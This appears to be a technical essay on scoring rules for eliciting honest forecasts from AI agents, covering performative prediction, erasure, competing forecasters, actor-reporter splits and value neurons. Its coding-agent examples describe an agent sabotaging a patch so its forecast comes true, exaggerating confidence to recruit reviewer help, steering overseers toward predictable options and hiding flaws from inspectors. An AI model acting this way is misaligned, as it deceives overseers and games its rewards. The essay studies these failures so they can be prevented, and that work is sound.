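The theorem restricts only questions about the effects of the action. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, the client observes some private evidence that the expert's recommendation can't influence, and the expert forecasts what it will be. A coding agent could similarly forecast whether the hidden tests include one on leap years. An honest forecast of this gets the same score on average whichever patch the agent submits, so the developer can give it any weight. But a large weight could lead the agent to spend its time looking for the answer, as with extra tests before a report.

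The client can also ask what goal reward the agent expects in each case, provided the client will see which case holds before it acts. Suppose the overseer knows which operating system a customer uses and the agent doesn't. The agent could recommend patch A for Linux with an expectation of 0.8 and patch C for Windows with an expectation of 0.6, and report a 75% chance that the customer uses Linux. A proper reward can strictly favor honesty about all three numbers, because each recommendation applies in only one case.

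This fails if a single patch has to serve both systems. Oesterheld and Conitzer's simplest rule multiplies each expectation by the probability of its case, and the part of an honest expert's reward that depends on the recommendation is half the sum of the squares of these products. If the two systems are equally likely, a patch with an expectation of 0.7 on both makes this part half of 0.35² + 0.35², or about 0.12. A patch with expectations of 1 and 0.36 makes it half of 0.5² + 0.18², or about 0.14. The agent would choose the second patch even though its overall expectation is 0.68, compared with 0.7 for the first.

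Another exception concerns overseers who would like to know in advance which result is coming. The theorem assumes an overseer who values each patch by the average of u, so that a half-and-half blend of two patches is worth the average of their separate values. These overseers value the blend less, a preference mathematicians call strictly convex. With such an overseer, a single reward can elicit both the best action and the full distribution of outcomes. The developer chooses a scoring rule under which an honest agent earns exactly what the overseer thinks the distribution is worth, so the agent does best by choosing the distribution the overseer likes most.

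Such preferences arise whenever the overseer has a further decision to make. Suppose the overseer can order extra servers in advance at a cost of 0.05, and a slowdown without them costs 0.2. Ordering is worthwhile if the chance of a slowdown is above 25%. Patch A with servers is worth 0.65, still more than patch C. If the developer includes these costs in the goal reward and lets the agent decide about the servers, the agent will submit patch A and order them. The overseer can then infer from the order that the agent puts the chance of a slowdown above 25%. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), which studies rewards for written advice, describes the general method of scoring a recommendation by its value to the client.

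If server capacity came in fine steps, every change in the probability would change the best order, so the order would reveal the exact probability. In that setting, a penalty of λ(r − z)² could be the actual loss from ordering the wrong capacity. The agent would still switch to patch C when λ exceeded 0.4, and this would be the right choice because the overseer would be better off with the more predictable patch.

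The client can also get around the theorem by sometimes ignoring the recommendation. In the method of Chen, Kash and colleagues, which Oesterheld and Conitzer describe, the expert forecasts the outcome of every available action. The client usually takes the best one but has a small chance of taking each of the others. If it takes an action that had a 5% chance, it multiplies the forecasting score by 20. The low chance and the large multiplier cancel, so on average the expert's score is the same as if the client had tested every forecast. The expert therefore gains nothing by steering the client to a predictable action.

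This might be tolerable for a choice between two patches, if the overseer can accept occasionally installing the worse one. But a coding agent can write an enormous number of different patches and can't forecast the result of each. The multipliers would also make the training signal very noisy.

### Forecasters who can bring about the event

So far, the agent has chosen between patches that someone might write anyway, but it could also change a patch solely to make its forecast come true. If the hidden tests ignore speed, the agent can add a pause to patch A so that the patch always slows the program, report r = 1 and earn 0.7. The original patch A earns 0.7 − 0.25λ, so for any λ above zero the agent does best by slowing the program on purpose. The earlier bound still holds because the pause doesn't reduce the goal reward, but the bound limits only the losses that u measures. This incentive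 to cause the predicted outcome is the strongest reason to be careful with side questions, even at a tiny weight.

Shi and colleagues study this problem in prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. A market on whether a terrorist attack will happen may reward someone for carrying one out, and a company's internal market on a product launch may reward sabotage. The principal is the person or organization that wants the forecast. Shi and colleagues call a mechanism principal-aligned if it gives forecasters no incentive to take actions that harm the principal, and they characterize all the proper scoring rules that meet this standard.

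Paying people to improve on the previous forecast can give them an incentive for sabotage. For example, a company starts with a forecast of 0.5 that its product launch will succeed. Engineers revise the forecast in turn, and each earns the previous forecast's squared error minus the squared error of their own. An engineer who lowers it from 0.5 to 0.3 earns 0.16 if the launch fails and loses 0.24 if it succeeds, so she would gain 0.40 by making it fail. If the company instead pays her 2qu − q², where q is her forecast and u is 1 if the launch succeeds and 0 if it fails, she earns 0.51 if it succeeds and loses 0.09 if it fails.

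Both payments give her the same incentive to report honestly, but the aligned payment can cost the company more. In the market, each engineer's error cancels against the next one's payment, so the total never exceeds 0.25, however many take part. Under the aligned payment nothing cancels, and the company may owe each engineer up to 1. Shi and colleagues prove more generally that, in the worst case, the ratio of what a principal-aligned mechanism must pay to what an unaligned one pays grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. They obtain a similar result when the principal's preferences are uncertain or the forecasters can take only certain actions.

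This overpayment matters to a company with a budget, but rewards in training cost the developer nothing. The more relevant problem for a coding agent is that an aligned side question becomes a second goal. Let f be 1 if the program stays fast and 0 if it doesn't, and add λ(2sf − s²) to u, where s is the reported chance that it stays fast. The agent now has no reason to insert a pause. But it earns 0.7 + 0.25λ from patch A and 0.6 + λ from patch C, so it switches to patch C once λ exceeds about 0.13. The developer therefore has to decide how much speed is worth, which amounts to including it in the goal.

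Good forecasts can even hide the problem. *Trading On A Rigged Game* (Chakraborty and Das, 2016) models two traders, Alice and Bob, who bet in turn on the average of two votes and then cast those votes themselves. Once Alice has pushed the price down, she does better to vote for the low outcome whatever Bob does. If Bob is likely enough to trade, the two effectively collude. For example, with squared error and an opening price of 0.5, Alice moves the price to 0.25, Bob moves it to 0, and both then vote for the low outcome. The final forecast is exactly right, but it doesn't depend on Bob's private information. But if Bob probably won't trade, in which case he votes honestly, Alice's price matches the outcome she expects.

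A coding agent that controls whether its program slows down is in a similar position, and an overseer who checked its calibration would find no errors.

### When the agent has a stake in the answer

A stake in the event can also distort the agent's report, even if the agent can no longer influence anything. Kadane and Winkler (1988), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, show that the probabilities people report can depend on how they value money, because of the payments for forecasting and anything else they stand to gain or lose from the event. They examine lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes as ways of eliciting a probability.

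Consider a forecaster who values extra reward less the more she already has. Let p be her real probability, r her report, and U′ the value to her of one more unit of reward. Under squared error, her best report satisfies

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × U′(if the event happens)/U′(if it does not).

If extra reward is worth the same to her in both cases, the last fraction is 1 and she reports r = p, whatever her stake in the event. Suppose instead that she will be twice as rich if patch A passes as if it fails, and that being twice as rich halves the value of a unit of reward to her. If the forecasting payment is small compared with her stake, her odds fall from 7/3 to 7/6 and she reports about 0.54 instead of 0.7. She is using the report as insurance, since a low forecast pays more if the patch fails, which is when she most needs the reward.

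A risk-averse forecaster shades her reports towards 0.5 even without an outside stake, because a report of 0.5 earns the same whatever happens. She shades them more when the payments are larger. Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs*, analyze how reports shift when payments rise, when the forecaster has a financial stake in the event, and when she can hedge with a further action. Their theory covers every proper scoring rule and every risk-averse forecaster, and together with their experiments it shows that reports are distorted in complex ways. Using a small λ to shrink the payments reduces the pull towards 0.5 but doesn't remove the effect of an outside stake.

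A coding agent always has a stake, because the goal reward depends on its patch. Ordinary reinforcement learning removes the distortion because it maximizes average reward, so every unit of reward counts equally. But a developer can accidentally reintroduce the distortion by setting all negative total rewards to zero, perhaps to keep training stable. Suppose the developer does this and scores a pass/fail patch with u − λ(r − z)² for some λ up to 1. If the patch fails, the agent gets zero whatever it reported, so only its reports on successful patches affect its reward. If patch A slows the program in 40% of the cases where it passes and 73% of those where it fails, the overall chance is 50%, but the agent maximizes its reward by reporting 40%. If the score were u − (q − u)², again with negative totals set to zero, the agent would report a 100% chance of success for every patch.

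If an agent doesn't value reward in proportion to its size, the developer can turn the total reward into a lottery. The developer rescales the total to lie between 0 and 1, then gives a reward of 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise. An agent that prefers 1 to 0 and treats each task separately then does best by maximizing the expected total, however it values amounts in between. The lottery adds noise, and it works only if it includes the goal reward, u. If the agent received u separately, the lottery prize could be worth less to it after a success than after a failure, and the distortion would return. For human forecasters, *Dual Scoring* instead offers a scoring rule that keeps every misreport within a fixed limit, as long as the forecaster's risk aversion is also limited.

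## Reports that people read and act on

Overseers ask for reports so they can act on them, and their actions can change the outcome the agent was forecasting. Researchers call a forecast performative if it influences the outcome it describes. Proper scoring rules guarantee honesty only for forecasts that don't influence the outcome, so an agent may have reasons to distort reports that people act on.

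### Two reasons to distort a report

Suppose reviewers give more help to patches with confident reports because they prefer to spend time on work that looks likely to ship. Patch D passes every test with probability 0.4 if nobody reads the report, and with probability 0.4 + 0.2q if reviewers read a report that gives it probability q of passing. An honest report has to match the pass rate it produces, so q = 0.4 + 0.2q. The solution, q = 0.5, is called a fixed point.

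Under the reward 2qu − q², which otherwise produces both the best action and an honest report, the agent expects to earn

2q(0.4 + 0.2q) − q² = 0.8q − 0.6q².

This is highest at q = 0.67, when the patch really passes 53% of the time. The agent exaggerates to sway its readers toward the goal. The patch calculations in this section are original.

A forecaster whose only goal is accuracy can also distort a report to make the forecast come true. Its expected squared error includes the variance of the outcome, which is small when success or failure is nearly certain, so it gains by pushing the outcome towards the nearer extreme. If a weaker patch passes with probability 0.3 + 0.2q when the report is q, the honest report is 0.375, but a forecaster that minimizes squared error reports 0.33. The lower number discourages reviewers, so the patch fails more often and its result is easier to predict.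 Under 2qu − q², the agent would report 0.5 for the same patch, which would then pass 40% of the time.

Patch D separates the two motives. Its honest report is 0.5, where slightly raising or lowering the chance of passing makes the outcome no easier to predict, so a forecaster rewarded only for low squared error reports 0.5. For a patch that either passes or fails, 2qu − q² equals success minus squared error, so the whole exaggeration from 0.5 to 0.67 comes from the reward for success.

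Reinforcement learning can teach an agent either habit without the agent planning anything. The developer measures u after the reviewers have reacted, so reports that attract help tend to earn more reward, and training reinforces them. A forecaster that learns only from past results doesn't face this pressure during training, but *Joint Scoring Rules* lists several ways it could still influence outcomes. The forecaster might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or developers might keep whichever of many models scores best. A model trained only on historical data might also behave differently once it knows that its forecasts have effects.

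### How wrong the best-scoring report can be

If we treat the reward as a sale of shares, we can calculate the size of the distortion. An agent that reports q holds f(q) shares, each of which pays u. Let p be the pass rate that results from the report, and suppose that raising the report slightly raises p at a rate k. This adds k × f(q) to the value of the shares the agent already holds. It also makes the agent buy more shares at the price q when they are worth only p, which costs f′(q) × (q − p), where f′ is the rate at which f rises. The two effects balance at the best report, so

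q − p = k × f(q)/f′(q).

Under 2qu − q², the agent holds 2q shares, so the gap is kq. For patch D, the gap is 0.2 × 0.67, or 0.13. Under squared error, the agent holds 2q − 1 shares, which is negative for any report below 0.5, and the gap is k(q − 0.5).

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where only one report is honest and a different report scores best. They also show that if the effect of forecasts on outcomes varies randomly in a reasonably smooth way, the best-scoring report is almost never honest. Patch D under squared error is one of the rare exceptions.

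Their example of a bank run shows how much harm a small error can conceal. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. If the AI reports a probability q, the real probability becomes

q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

Forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run are all honest, because each produces exactly the probability it states. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected squared error, 0.09, so scoring the AI on accuracy doesn't favor the 10% forecast, which would probably spare the bank. The AI can score better than with either by announcing that a run is certain. This makes the real probability 94.6% and lowers the expected squared error to 0.054 (an original calculation from their formula). That forecast is about five percentage points too high, and it probably destroys the bank.

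For a yes-or-no event, a developer can make the gap as small as desired by using a different scoring rule. If the number of shares grows exponentially with the report, as e^(Kq), then f(q)/f′(q) in the formula for the gap is 1/K, and the gap is k/K. With K = 20, the agent reports 0.51 for patch D, which then passes 50% of the time. But the penalty for a misreport of a given size is almost nine million times as large when the true pass rate is 0.9 as when it is 0.1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a strong guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. They point out that a model trained this way could forecast much worse in the range where errors are penalized lightly.

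No scoring rule gives an equally strong guarantee when the agent reports probabilities for three or more outcomes. If the developer knows only a limit on how strongly forecasts influence outcomes, some error must remain, and it grows at least in proportion to that limit. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated ways for forecasts to affect them, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

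Oesterheld and colleagues also examine training methods that treat the outcome as fixed while they adjust the forecast. A developer could collect results under the current forecaster, train the next one to predict those results, and repeat. For patch D, a first forecast of 0 would produce a pass rate of 0.4, a forecast of 0.4 would produce 0.48, and later forecasts would approach the honest 0.5. For the bank, forecasts would approach 10% if the first one was below 60%, and 90% if it was above. Whether the bank survived would then depend on the chance choice of a first forecast, but at least the forecaster would have no incentive to cause a run.

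Sometimes no honest forecast exists, because people's response to any forecast makes it wrong. *Joint Scoring Rules* describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is over 70%. For one type of patient, the chance of death is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. If the forecast is 90%, these patients get the care and their chance of death falls to 20%, but if the forecast is then changed to 20%, they lose the care and the chance returns to 90%. Repeated training would therefore switch back and forth between the two forecasts. A forecaster that chose the best-scoring number would report exactly 70%, just low enough to prevent the extra care, and 90% of these patients would die.

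### Payments and audits

Forecasters may also have a stake in what readers do, apart from any reward for accuracy. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, and will otherwise rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster gets a small kickback from the hall's owner if she rents it. Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the reported chance of rain is above 40%, the forecaster believes it is 30%, and the kickback is worth 0.1 on the scale of squared error. Reporting just over 40% raises the forecaster's expected penalty by about 0.01 but earns the kickback, so the forecaster benefits from exaggerating the chance of rain.

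The mayor can remove the incentive by deducting 0.1 from the forecaster's pay whenever she rents the hall, which cancels the kickback and leaves only the penalty for inaccuracy. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty best in this setting is a proper score minus the decision's value to the forecaster. The mayor doesn't need to reveal her threshold, as long as the forecaster trusts her to make the deduction. She may have to pay more overall, though, because a forecaster who expects to lose money could refuse to take part.

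If the kickback is really worth 0.11, the forecaster still gains 0.01 when the mayor rents the hall, which is enough to make a misreport of up to 0.1 worthwhile. A forecaster who believes the chance is 31% could then report just above 40%. The damage is limited because the forecaster can wrongly persuade the mayor only when the real chance is fairly close to the mayor's threshold, where the mayor has little preference between the two venues.

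In Boutilier's model, the decision has no effect on the event, since renting a hall doesn't make it rain. Reviewers do affect whether a patch works, but the same idea helps if the developer knows how they respond. Under 2qu − q², an agent that reports q on patch D holds 2q shares, and raising the report increases the value of each at a rate of 0.2. Adding this up from 0 to q gives a total benefit of 0.2q². If the developer deducts that amount, the agent expects

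0.8q − 0.6q² − 0.2q² = 0.8q − 0.8q²,

and its best report is the honest 0.5. But if help actually adds 0.3q to the pass rate while the developer still deducts 0.2q², the agent reports 0.67 for a patch that passes 60% of the time.

Audits require less knowledge of how readers react. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models an event whose probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. Chan counts a report as honest if it matches the probability before the forecast, rather than the fixed point. If that probability is 0.7 and the event's probability moves a fifth of the way towards the forecast, a forecaster that minimizes expected squared error reports 0.77. Adding an audit whose expected penalty equals the squared distance between the report and 0.7 lowers the best report to 0.725, and an audit ten times as severe lowers it to 0.704. Increasing the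 penalty further never brings the report all the way to 0.7, because the penalty for a tiny exaggeration is always close to zero.

The direction of the distortion depends on how people respond. Voters may stay home if a forecast shows their candidate as almost certain to win, so an extreme forecast can make the result less certain. In Chan's model of this effect, forecasters understate probabilities above one half and overstate those below it. A developer who misjudges how people respond could therefore correct reports in the wrong direction.

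Chan's remedy is to pay the forecaster a flat amount and rely entirely on audits, which makes honesty the best choice under either response. This requires an auditor who is more likely to catch larger misreports, for example by obtaining a financial institution's internal documents. Overseers have no comparable record of what a coding agent expected, and if they had one, they wouldn't need the agent's report.

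### Erasing the report before anyone reads it

The erasure method in *True answers from AI* avoids the need to model readers. The AI earns 2qu − q² only if a random process erases its number q before anyone reads it, which happens with a small probability, say 10%. The AI therefore chooses q as if nobody will ever see it.

Erasing a message must leave people unable to work out what it contained, even by examining the machine, so deleting a file is not enough. Otherwise, the message could influence them in the cases that are scored. Someone must also measure u after an erasure, or there would be no result to score.

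The number people read is what the AI expects if nobody reads its report. Armstrong assumes that u doesn't depend on the message or on whether the process erases it, so the AI's expectation is the same whether or not people read the report. For patch D, the two expectations differ. An agent that earns rewards only after erasures reports 0.4, its honest expectation of the pass rate if nobody reads the report, but reviewers who see 0.4 will help enough to raise the pass rate to 0.48.

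This may be the more useful number. In the intensive care unit, if patients without a forecast receive no extra care, the honest report under erasure is 90%. Doctors who read it provide the extra care, and most of these patients survive. But the hospital must withhold some forecasts and let those patients go without extra care so that it can score the rest. For a patch, an erasure only means missing some help.

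#### An agent that also acts

For the agent that also pursues a goal, Armstrong's reply to the commenter restricted the goal reward as well as the report score, so that both count only if the random process erases one particular future message. For patch D, the agent then expects

0.4 + 0.8q − q²

if the process erases its message, so its best report is 0.4. Since neither reward counts when people read the message, it has no reason to recruit help.

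This agent acts roughly as Armstrong expected, like one that pursues just the goal, only if the best action is the same whether or not anyone reads the report. Suppose patch G passes 45% of the time with or without help. Patch D passes 40% of the time when its report is unread and 48% when people read a report of 0.4. If people read 90% of reports, patch D passes 47.2% of the time overall, which makes it the better patch. The agent still submits patch G, because it compares the pass rates for unread reports.

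In a later edit to his reply, Armstrong acknowledged that the design also causes problems after the message. He didn't describe them, but one follows from the reward. Once the agent learns that people have read its message, it can no longer get any reward, so it has no reason to fix a fault that a customer finds or to avoid causing one. Nine training rounds in ten therefore produce no reward, and training does little to shape what the agent does after someone reads its message.

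He suggested resetting the agent's reward to the goal at that point. This would give the agent a reason to keep working, but it would come too late to change which patch the agent had already chosen. The agent would also benefit again from influencing its readers, so any later report would need its own erasure.

#### Restricting only the report score

A developer might try to avoid these problems by always rewarding the goal and restricting only the report score to erased messages. This makes the distortion much worse. With a 10% chance of erasure, the agent expects the following on patch D:

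0.9(0.4 + 0.2q) + 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.1(0.8q − q²) = 0.4 + 0.26q − 0.1q².

This keeps rising until q = 1.3, but a report can't exceed 1, so the agent reports 1. It says the patch is certain to pass, and the patch then passes 60% of the time. The agent benefits from persuading people in nine cases out of ten but is penalized for inaccuracy in only one. Without erasure, it would have reported 0.67.

| Chance of erasure | Agent's report | Pass rate when people read it |
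|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 60% |
| 25% | 0.70 | 54% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.41 | 48% |

The report at 50% happens to match the pass rate, but it would not with a different starting rate or a different response from reviewers. The developer could instead make the report score larger to compensate for its rarity. With a 10% chance of erasure, the agent reports 0.49 if the score is ten times its original size and 0.41 if it is a hundred times, compared with the 0.4 it expects for an unread patch. But the score then outweighs the goal reward, and it depends only on how the patch performs when unread, so the agent again has reason to choose patch G over patch D.

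### Forecasting the result of each option

Overseers can also avoid influencing a forecast by asking what would happen under each decision they might make. The hospital could ask for a patient's chance of death with extra care and without it. Reading these numbers affects which decision the doctors make, but not what would follow from it.

The forecaster can still steer the decision. If the hospital scores only the forecast for the option it chooses, honest forecasts lead to extra care and an expected squared error of 0.16. Without the extra care, an honest forecast of 90% has an expected squared error of 0.09. The forecaster therefore does best by falsely claiming that extra care would make death even more likely. *Joint Scoring Rules* cites a proof by Othman and Sandholm that no rule for a single forecaster can fix this if it treats all outcomes alike and the client always takes the option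 with the best forecast.

Chen and colleagues show how the same problem arises in a market. A company must invest in either solar or wind energy, and experts take turns updating a public forecast. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. If she corrects the solar forecast, the company invests in wind and she earns nothing, because she didn't improve the wind forecast. So she corrects the solar forecast and claims wind has no chance. The company invests in solar, and she expects to be paid for reducing the solar forecast's squared error by 1/9.

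They prove that in such a market, honest forecasts require every option to have some chance, however small, of being chosen. If two experts disagree only about an option the company will never take, they expect the same payment from any given forecast, so no payment can lead them to make different forecasts.

If the company takes the less promising option 5% of the time and uses the multipliers described earlier, the expert expects to gain the same 1/9 from honestly correcting the solar forecast. She would lose an average of 0.4², or 0.16, by claiming that wind has no chance, which is more than the 1/9 she expects to gain from the solar forecast.

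The company loses little by occasionally investing in solar, but a hospital can't withhold lifesaving care at random to keep its forecaster honest. *Joint Scoring Rules* also objects that people may not know exactly how likely they are to take each option, and that very small probabilities require enormous amounts of training data. If an option has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being taken, the developer would wait about a thousand rounds for a result and then give that result a thousand times the normal weight.

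### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson's proposal in *Joint Scoring Rules* lets the client always take the best option by hiring two forecasters and scoring each against the other. If their reports for the chosen option are q₁ and q₂, the first earns

(q₂ − u)² − (q₁ − u)²

and the second earns the opposite amount. Whatever one gains, the other loses. With Q as the true expectation for that option, the average of this score is

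(q₂ − Q)² − (q₁ − Q)².

Variance made predictable options attractive to a single forecaster. Here, an unpredictable option lowers both forecasters' scores by the same amount, so the effect cancels out. If both are honest, each expects a net score of zero whichever option the client takes.

The client also needs a rule for conflicting reports. In Hudson's main version, it considers only the most favorable forecast for each option and chooses the option that looks best. Suppose both of the hospital's forecasters claim that patients given extra care have a 95% chance of death. If either switches to the honest 20%, the hospital will provide the care, and that forecaster will gain an average of 0.75², or 0.56, at the other's expense, so they can't sustain the lie. If both instead claim that patients do well without extra care, either can report the true 90% chance of death without changing the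 hospital's decision, because the hospital still follows the more favorable forecast. The honest forecaster again gains from the other's error.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (a pair of reports that neither forecaster can improve on alone), the client takes its preferred option and gets honest forecasts for it. He also proves that any scoring rule that achieves this and treats all outcomes alike must have this zero-sum form, apart from a term that depends only on the other forecaster's report. He concludes that an incentive for this kind of honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

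The forecasters have less reason to be honest about options the client doesn't take. They gain nothing by lying about those options, but they may lose nothing either. By choosing at random, the client can make honesty strictly better than lying for every option it might take. Unlike the method of Chen and colleagues, this doesn't require giving terrible options any chance of being chosen. A client could also find the best of 1,024 options in ten comparisons by repeatedly comparing one half of the remaining options with the other.

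The proofs assume that both forecasters have the same information, and the guarantee can fail without it. Suppose one forecaster correctly expects patch A to pass 70% of its tests and patch C to pass 60%. The other agrees about patch A but wrongly expects 30% for patch C. If the better-informed forecaster is honest, the client takes patch A and both earn zero. If it reports 71% for patch C instead, the client takes patch C, which is worse, and the better-informed forecaster gains 0.3² − 0.11², or about 0.08, because its rival's forecast for that patch is further off. Hudson lists this assumption as a subject for future work but considers it less worrying when both forecasts come from one model.

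#### Experiments with competing forecasts

Hudson tested the idea in a simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities of the outcomes. A simulated client with random preferences usually chose the actions that looked best in a trained model's forecasts. Hudson let the training algorithm account for how each forecast would change the client's choice, so that the model would learn to manipulate the client if that improved its score.

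Without competition, the model learned to steer the client towards predictable actions. Its forecasts for the chosen actions became more accurate than those of the competing models. But its accuracy across all actions improved early on and then fell sharply, and the client's results stopped improving. Hudson created competition either by scoring the model against an identical copy of itself or by randomly switching off parts of the network to produce two slightly different forecasts from one model. With both methods, accuracy across all actions and the client's results kept improving.

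In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between slightly different forecasts removed the manipulation faster and more completely than competition with an identical copy. Competition with an identical copy worked about as well as stopping the algorithm from accounting for the client's reaction, as expected, since the two methods adjust the model in nearly the same way. A developer who can make that change to the algorithm may therefore gain little from an identical competitor. The result with slightly different forecasts is more promising, but Hudson can only speculate about its cause. Small random differences are also a much milder test than one forecaster knowing about a fault that the other has missed.

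A coding agent that earns the goal reward can't serve as either forecaster. Suppose an hour of review would raise its patch's pass rate from 0.4 to 0.5, and reviewers provide the hour only if they expect an improvement of at least 0.15. The agent can get the hour by reporting 0.55 for the reviewed patch. It loses an average of 0.0025 in the contest but raises its expected goal reward by 0.1. Competition removes the incentive to steer the reviewers' decision only if the forecasters have no stake in the result, so the forecasts would have to come from learners that don't earn the goal reward.

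## Giving the report to a second learner

Oesterheld has suggested that the client divide the work between two learners. The first, the actor, recommends an action and receives the goal reward u. The second, the reporter, sees the recommendation, forecasts what will happen and receives a proper score. The client follows the recommendation, observes the result and rewards both learners.

In the slowdown example, the actor submits patch A, which has the higher expected goal reward and a 50% chance of slowing the program. The reporter would do better with patch C, whose speed it could forecast with certainty, but it can't choose the patch. It can choose only the probability it reports, and it does best by honestly reporting 0.5.

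The developer can therefore ask the reporter any question whose answer someone will later observe, and give each question any weight. The reporter could state a probability for every possible value of u. These probabilities would distinguish patch A from a repair that always passes 70% of the tests. The reporter could also forecast how many customers will complain in the first month, if the developer is willing to wait a month for the score. The theorem on side questions doesn't apply, because it concerns a single agent that both chooses the action and earns the forecasting score.

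The split also works when the two learners know different things, whereas Hudson's contest between two forecasters can fail in that case. But the client has to score the outcome to reward the actor. In Hudson's contest, the client can read the forecasts and choose without scoring any outcome. Oesterheld doubts that avoiding scoring is much of an advantage, since people are probably better at judging one outcome that has happened than at comparing distributions of possible outcomes.

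The developer should ask for the forecast after the actor has chosen, because if the actor reads it first, the reporter can again gain by steering the choice. Reviewers who act on the forecast can still change the result, so the reporter may still need erasure or a similar safeguard. The actor's reward also shouldn't depend on the forecast, or the actor will learn to write patches that look good to the reporter.

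### Critics and general value functions

Reinforcement learning has used a similar division since at least the early 1980s. In actor-critic training, the actor chooses actions while a second learner, the critic, predicts how much reward the actor will earn. Developers use the critic mainly to speed up training. Fixing an easy bug is weak evidence that the actor chose well, so training can give less weight to a success that the critic predicted.

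Suppose the coding agent is halfway through a repair, and the critic predicts a final reward of 0.50. The agent rewrites a function that handles dates, the visible tests pass, and the critic's prediction rises to 0.70. No reward has arrived yet, but the prediction has risen by 0.20. This difference is the temporal-difference error. The training algorithm uses it to move the critic's earlier prediction part of the way towards the later one, for example from 0.50 to 0.52, and to make the actor more likely to rewrite the function in similar situations.

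The agent then submits the patch, which fails every hidden test, so u = 0. The error at this step is 0 − 0.70 = −0.70. With the same step size of 0.1, the critic's prediction for a finished rewrite falls to 0.63. The next time the agent rewrites such a function, the critic's prediction will rise by only 0.63 − 0.52 = 0.11, so the agent will get less credit for the rewrite. Over many rounds, the effect of the failure spreads back to the decisions that led to it.

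The algorithm has to treat the later prediction as fixed while it adjusts the earlier one. Suppose half of all repairs reach a state where success is certain, and the other half reach one where failure is certain. The right predictions are 0.5 at the start, then 1 or 0. If the critic could adjust all its predictions to minimize the squared temporal-difference errors, it would settle on 0.5, then 0.75 or 0.25. These predictions change more smoothly, but the later ones understate how certain the outcome is.

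A critic forecasts how well the actor will do if it keeps behaving as it does now, and the forecast goes out of date as the actor improves. In many systems the actor doesn't use the forecast to choose actions, so the developer can delete the critic after training without changing the actor's behavior. Other systems have no separate actor and take the action with the highest estimated value, which means the forecast determines the choice.

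In 2011, Sutton and colleagues extended the critic's task from predicting reward to predicting any signal a system can measure. A general value function is the expected total of such a signal, given a way of behaving and a rule for when to stop counting. If the signal is 1 when the finished program is slower and 0 otherwise, its expected total is the probability of a slowdown. The update is the same as before, except that this signal replaces the goal reward. The way of behaving can also differ from the actor's, so a developer could ask what would happen if the agent stopped now and restored the old code. Sutton and colleagues had a robot learn many such predictions at once from a single stream of sensor data.

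### Reading value estimates in language models

GRPO, the algorithm used in several of the experiments on stated confidence, does not use a critic. A developer who wants a critic's forecast from a model trained with GRPO can train a critic separately or try to read the forecast from the model's activations.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, tried the second approach. They used temporal-difference errors to train a small network on a model's activations to predict at each step whether the model would eventually answer correctly. After they removed most of its inputs, the network predicted success about as well from fewer than 1% of the model's neurons, which they call value neurons. Predictions made before the model had written anything were only moderately good. At the end of a response, the network ranked a correct answer above an incorrect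 one more than 80% of the time in most tests.

They also looked for neurons whose activity followed changes in the model's prospects. In one example, such a neuron's activity dropped sharply when the model made a logical error. An overseer could use a signal like that to find the step where a repair went wrong, instead of receiving one number for the whole patch.

To test whether the model needs its value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them to zero in one layer at a time. Accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons left accuracy above 73%. Scores on two tests of factual recall hardly changed.

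This shows that the neurons matter for reasoning, but it is weak evidence that the model uses them to judge its prospects. Xu and colleagues call the experiments preliminary and note that the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations, whose removal could disrupt the model for other reasons. Researchers could get stronger evidence from the test proposed earlier for beliefs, by editing the decoded estimate and seeing whether the model's choices change.

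### Whose belief the forecast expresses

The commenter on *True answers from AI* objected that scoring predictions reveals only the beliefs of a learner trained to predict. Separating the reporter from the actor makes this limitation explicit, since the report now gives the reporter's expectation rather than the actor's.

Suppose 90% of a certain kind of patch pass every test, and the other 10% fail every test because of a leap-year fault. While working on the date code, the actor notices which patches have the fault. It has no time to repair them and nothing better to submit, so it submits them anyway. The reporter sees only the finished patches and can't tell which are faulty. It reports 0.9 for each patch, while the actor expects 1 for the sound ones and 0 for the faulty ones. The reporter is honest and perfectly calibrated, and no scoring rule could improve its forecast, because it already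 reports its actual estimate.

A more intelligent reporter might do no better. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) describes how an agent can have an advantage over a smarter overseer because it knows how it produced its output. One example uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The agent chooses a string of digits that begins with 111, applies the function and hands over the result. It knows how the original string began, but the overseer can't work this out. If a reporter knew only that the agent chooses such a string half of the time, its honest forecast for each result would be a 0.5 probability that the original string began with 111. In a less artificial example, the agent solves a Sudoku puzzle and hands over part of its solution. The overseer can find solutions of its own, but most of them don't match that part, so it can't tell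 whether the part belongs to any full solution. A coding agent that hides a weakness in a program has the same kind of advantage over whoever inspects the code.

### What the reporter can learn from the actor

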